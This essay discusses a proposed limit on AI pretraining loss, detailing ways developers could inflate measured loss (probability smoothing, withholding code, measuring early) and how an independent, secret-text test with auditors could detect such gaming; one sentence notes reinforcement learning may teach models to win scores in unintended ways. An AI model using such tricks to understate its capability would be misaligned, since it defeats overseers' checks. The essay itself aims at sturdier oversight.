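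A developer could do something similar in a less obvious way. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.67 and the limit is 0.70. Before the test, the developer adds a step that multiplies all the model's probabilities by 0.95 and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the whole vocabulary. This raises the loss on each token by up to 0.051 nats, since −ln 0.95 is about 0.051. The measured loss rises to about 0.72, and the model appears to be within the limit. The network has not changed, and the developer can remove the extra step after the test.

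Other methods would look more like ordinary engineering. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining, measure the loss on code, and then add the code in a later stage that it calls post-training. Such a stage can have a large effect. Code Llama, for example, compresses new code much better than the Llama 2 model it came from. A developer could also get a higher loss by measuring the model before pretraining ends. Any limit must therefore define when pretraining ends.

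Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Davidmanheim's post that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a developer could trivially do so by sabotaging its results on a known dataset. A company that uses perplexity to guide its own research has no reason to make it worse, so OpenAI's past figures are probably free of this problem. If such figures decided whether OpenAI could train its next model, the company would have a reason to raise them.

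A developer could also obey the limit and improve its models in other ways. For example, it might pretrain a smaller model and apply more reinforcement learning to it. Kaplan considers this potentially more dangerous because reinforcement learning may teach a model to earn high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI means to allow unlimited post-training. If Ivanov's estimate from open models carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov adds that this might still be better than nothing, or even the right amount.

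Research would also continue during a pause. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the time finding better training methods. Stein-Perlman argues more strongly that these methods would accumulate, and that the pause would probably end suddenly if another country stole them. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computation companies use, or make them wait before using new models.

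The argument for measuring loss instead of computation is that training is becoming more efficient. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computation alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from needing less computation for the same result. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A fixed limit on the computation for one training run would allow better models every year as methods improve, while a fixed limit on loss would prevent this, at least for the part of a model's ability that comes from pretraining.

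### What a comparable test would need

A limit that applied equally to several companies would need a test that none of them controlled. Each company now scores itself on its own private code. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's post nor a later essay by Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names an outside verifier. According to the essay, OpenAI paused training and evaluating its top models in September. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Outsiders could not use published losses to judge either decision.

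To compare their models by pretraining loss, companies would all have to use the same text, and none could have trained on it. OpenAI's code would be unsuitable, even if the company shared it, because it would give OpenAI an advantage. An independent body could commission unpublished text or buy access to private archives. The text should include code, several languages and several kinds of writing, each scored separately so that a change in one company's training mixture would be visible. It would need to stay secret for years, because replacing it would reduce the risk of leaks but make new scores not directly comparable with old ones. When the testers did have to replace it, they could run the same models on the old and new text to connect the two scales.

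The result should be in bits per byte, as in any comparison between tokenizers. The testers would also have to fix the length of each passage, how much preceding text the model may use, what it receives before the first token, and how to average the results. They would then have to choose which version of the model to score. The last finished base model is the obvious choice, but many companies mix ordinary text and solved problems in the later stages of training, so the base model may not be clearly separate from later versions.

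A test used to enforce a limit also has to detect artificially high losses. Testers could briefly train a copy of the model on other passages of the same kind and then measure it again. Xuyang and colleagues used a similar step so that the format of base models' answers would not lower their scores. A model whose developer had suppressed a letter or withheld code should improve unusually quickly, and the testers could use the lower loss as the result. This would make the test harder to game, though a developer might find a way to slow down that improvement.

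The testers also need enough access to the model to run the test. Commercial interfaces don't return the probability of each token in a text, and a model that a company uses only internally may have no public interface at all. The companies will not want to hand over their parameters, and the testers can't safely send them the text. The auditors that Kaplan suggests placing inside companies could run the test on the company's computers, check that the model is the one the company actually uses, and make sure no copy of the text remains. They would need to be independent of every company subject to the limit and free to publish a result that a company disliked.

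As a smaller step that requires none of this, OpenAI and Anthropic could each run the same open-weight models on their private code and publish the scores. If one model scored 1.10 on OpenAI's code and 0.95 on Anthropic's, for example, and a dozen others showed a steady relationship between the two scores, outsiders could roughly translate one company's curve into the other's scale. The translation would be least reliable for the companies' strongest models, which lie outside the range of the open ones.
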